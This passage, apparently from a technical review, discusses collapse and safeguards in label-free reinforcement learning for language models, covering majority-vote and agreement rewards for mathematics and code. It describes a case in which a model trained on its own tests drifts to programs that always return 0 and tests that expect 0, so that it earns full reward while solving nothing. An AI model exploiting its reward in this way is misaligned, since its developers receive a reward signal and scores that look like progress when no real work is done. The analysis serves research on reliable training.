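where δ is the initial size of the shared bias and λ measures how strongly it affects each problem. F₀ is the push at the start of training, and F\* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. If δ is 0.01, λ is 0.2 and the model starts out giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, F₀ is 0.058 and the threshold is about 220 problems.

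Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Removing the shared bias from a small neural network also prevented collapse. The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse, and it underestimated the risk. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell under every reward they tested that was based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers.

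### When wrong rewards cancel out

Many rewards can be wrong without sending training in the wrong direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each update combines many problems, so unrelated errors tend to cancel. In one batch of mathematics problems, the most common answer was wrong on 76. The update rewarded those wrong answers, but it still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems because of what the model learned from the rest of the batch.

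Randomly reversing up to 30% of the verified rewards did not change the average direction of the updates, but reversing the same share by a common rule based on response length did. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on whether the errors push in the same direction across problems, not on how many there are. Even so, training with verified answers led to better final results than training on the vote.

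A coder and a tester can share two kinds of mistake, which affect training differently. If both misread a single problem in the same way, the selector fails on that problem, but the mistake may do little harm to training because other problems outweigh it. A general habit, such as ignoring empty lists in both solutions and tests, can affect many problems in the same way, and training would then strengthen it.

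### Agreement rewards for code

Two studies tested agreement rewards on programs and found a milder problem than collapse. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for giving the most common outputs on LiveCodeBench's official inputs. The programs' average accuracy rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. The margins of error are several points wide, although the decline appeared in all four versions. Launer and colleagues suggest that the model's programs often agreed on wrong outputs, so the training reinforced errors.

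In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own test inputs and scored each program by the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output. Among Qwen3-4B's programs, 44.2% of those with a perfect score were wrong, compared with 92.0% of those with a score of 0.5 or less. A low score was therefore better evidence that a program was wrong than a perfect score was that it was right, so they designed a reward that lowers the probability of the programs with the least agreement and never directly rewards the others.

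| Training of Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Reward for agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Reward for passing public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Penalty for low agreement | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Penalizing disagreement worked better than a reward based on verified public tests, although those tests were incomplete. The method also limits how random the model's output can become. Training with a similar penalty but without this limit soon became unstable, so the gains do not come from the penalty alone.

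### Which safeguards prevent collapse

ZeroCoder requires agreement between solutions and tests, which is harder to achieve than agreement among final answers. But the same model writes both, so they could still collapse together. Suppose the model starts writing programs that return 0 for every input and tests that expect 0. The programs pass the tests, and the selector chooses them. An altered copy that returns 1 fails the tests, so the tests also get credit for catching it. The rank filter cannot stop this because it runs only once, before training.

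ZeroCoder also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its coefficient is 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues generally used, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent collapse. A stronger penalty may help. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained one model as both coder and source of rewards, and the model's HumanEval score fell. Doubling the penalty while reducing the weight of the reward training recovered most of the loss, but because both changed at once, the effect of the penalty alone is unclear.

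Recalibration cannot help a model that no longer writes any correct solutions, because there are none to select. The ten labelled problems would still reveal the collapse, since the selected solutions would fail on nearly all of them, and someone could then stop the training. The verified tests in CURE and the corrected tests in Code-A1 give more direct protection, because a program that always returns 0 fails most of them and receives little reward.

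Fan and colleagues do not report a collapse of this kind, but they stopped training after 150 steps of 32 problems each, or 4,800 problems counting repeats. Accuracy on DAPO began to fall only after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so ZeroCoder's results show that solutions and tests can improve each other for a while, but not that the improvement would last.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for collapse when training on mathematics problems. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set; 1% of the DAPO problems was enough. Another was to train only on the third of the problems with the strongest agreement, which delayed the collapse without using labels. The third was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model could not raise its reward by changing the majority. This kept training stable and gave results comparable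 to the best results obtained when the majority answers were updated during training.

Fixed answers do not correct the original model's mistakes, but they stop training from making the reward less accurate. The equivalent for code would be to run a selector once on the original model's solutions and tests, then reward new solutions for matching the selected ones. Fan and colleagues did not try this. Their coder-only version used fixed tests, but it kept incorrect tests and required solutions to pass them all.
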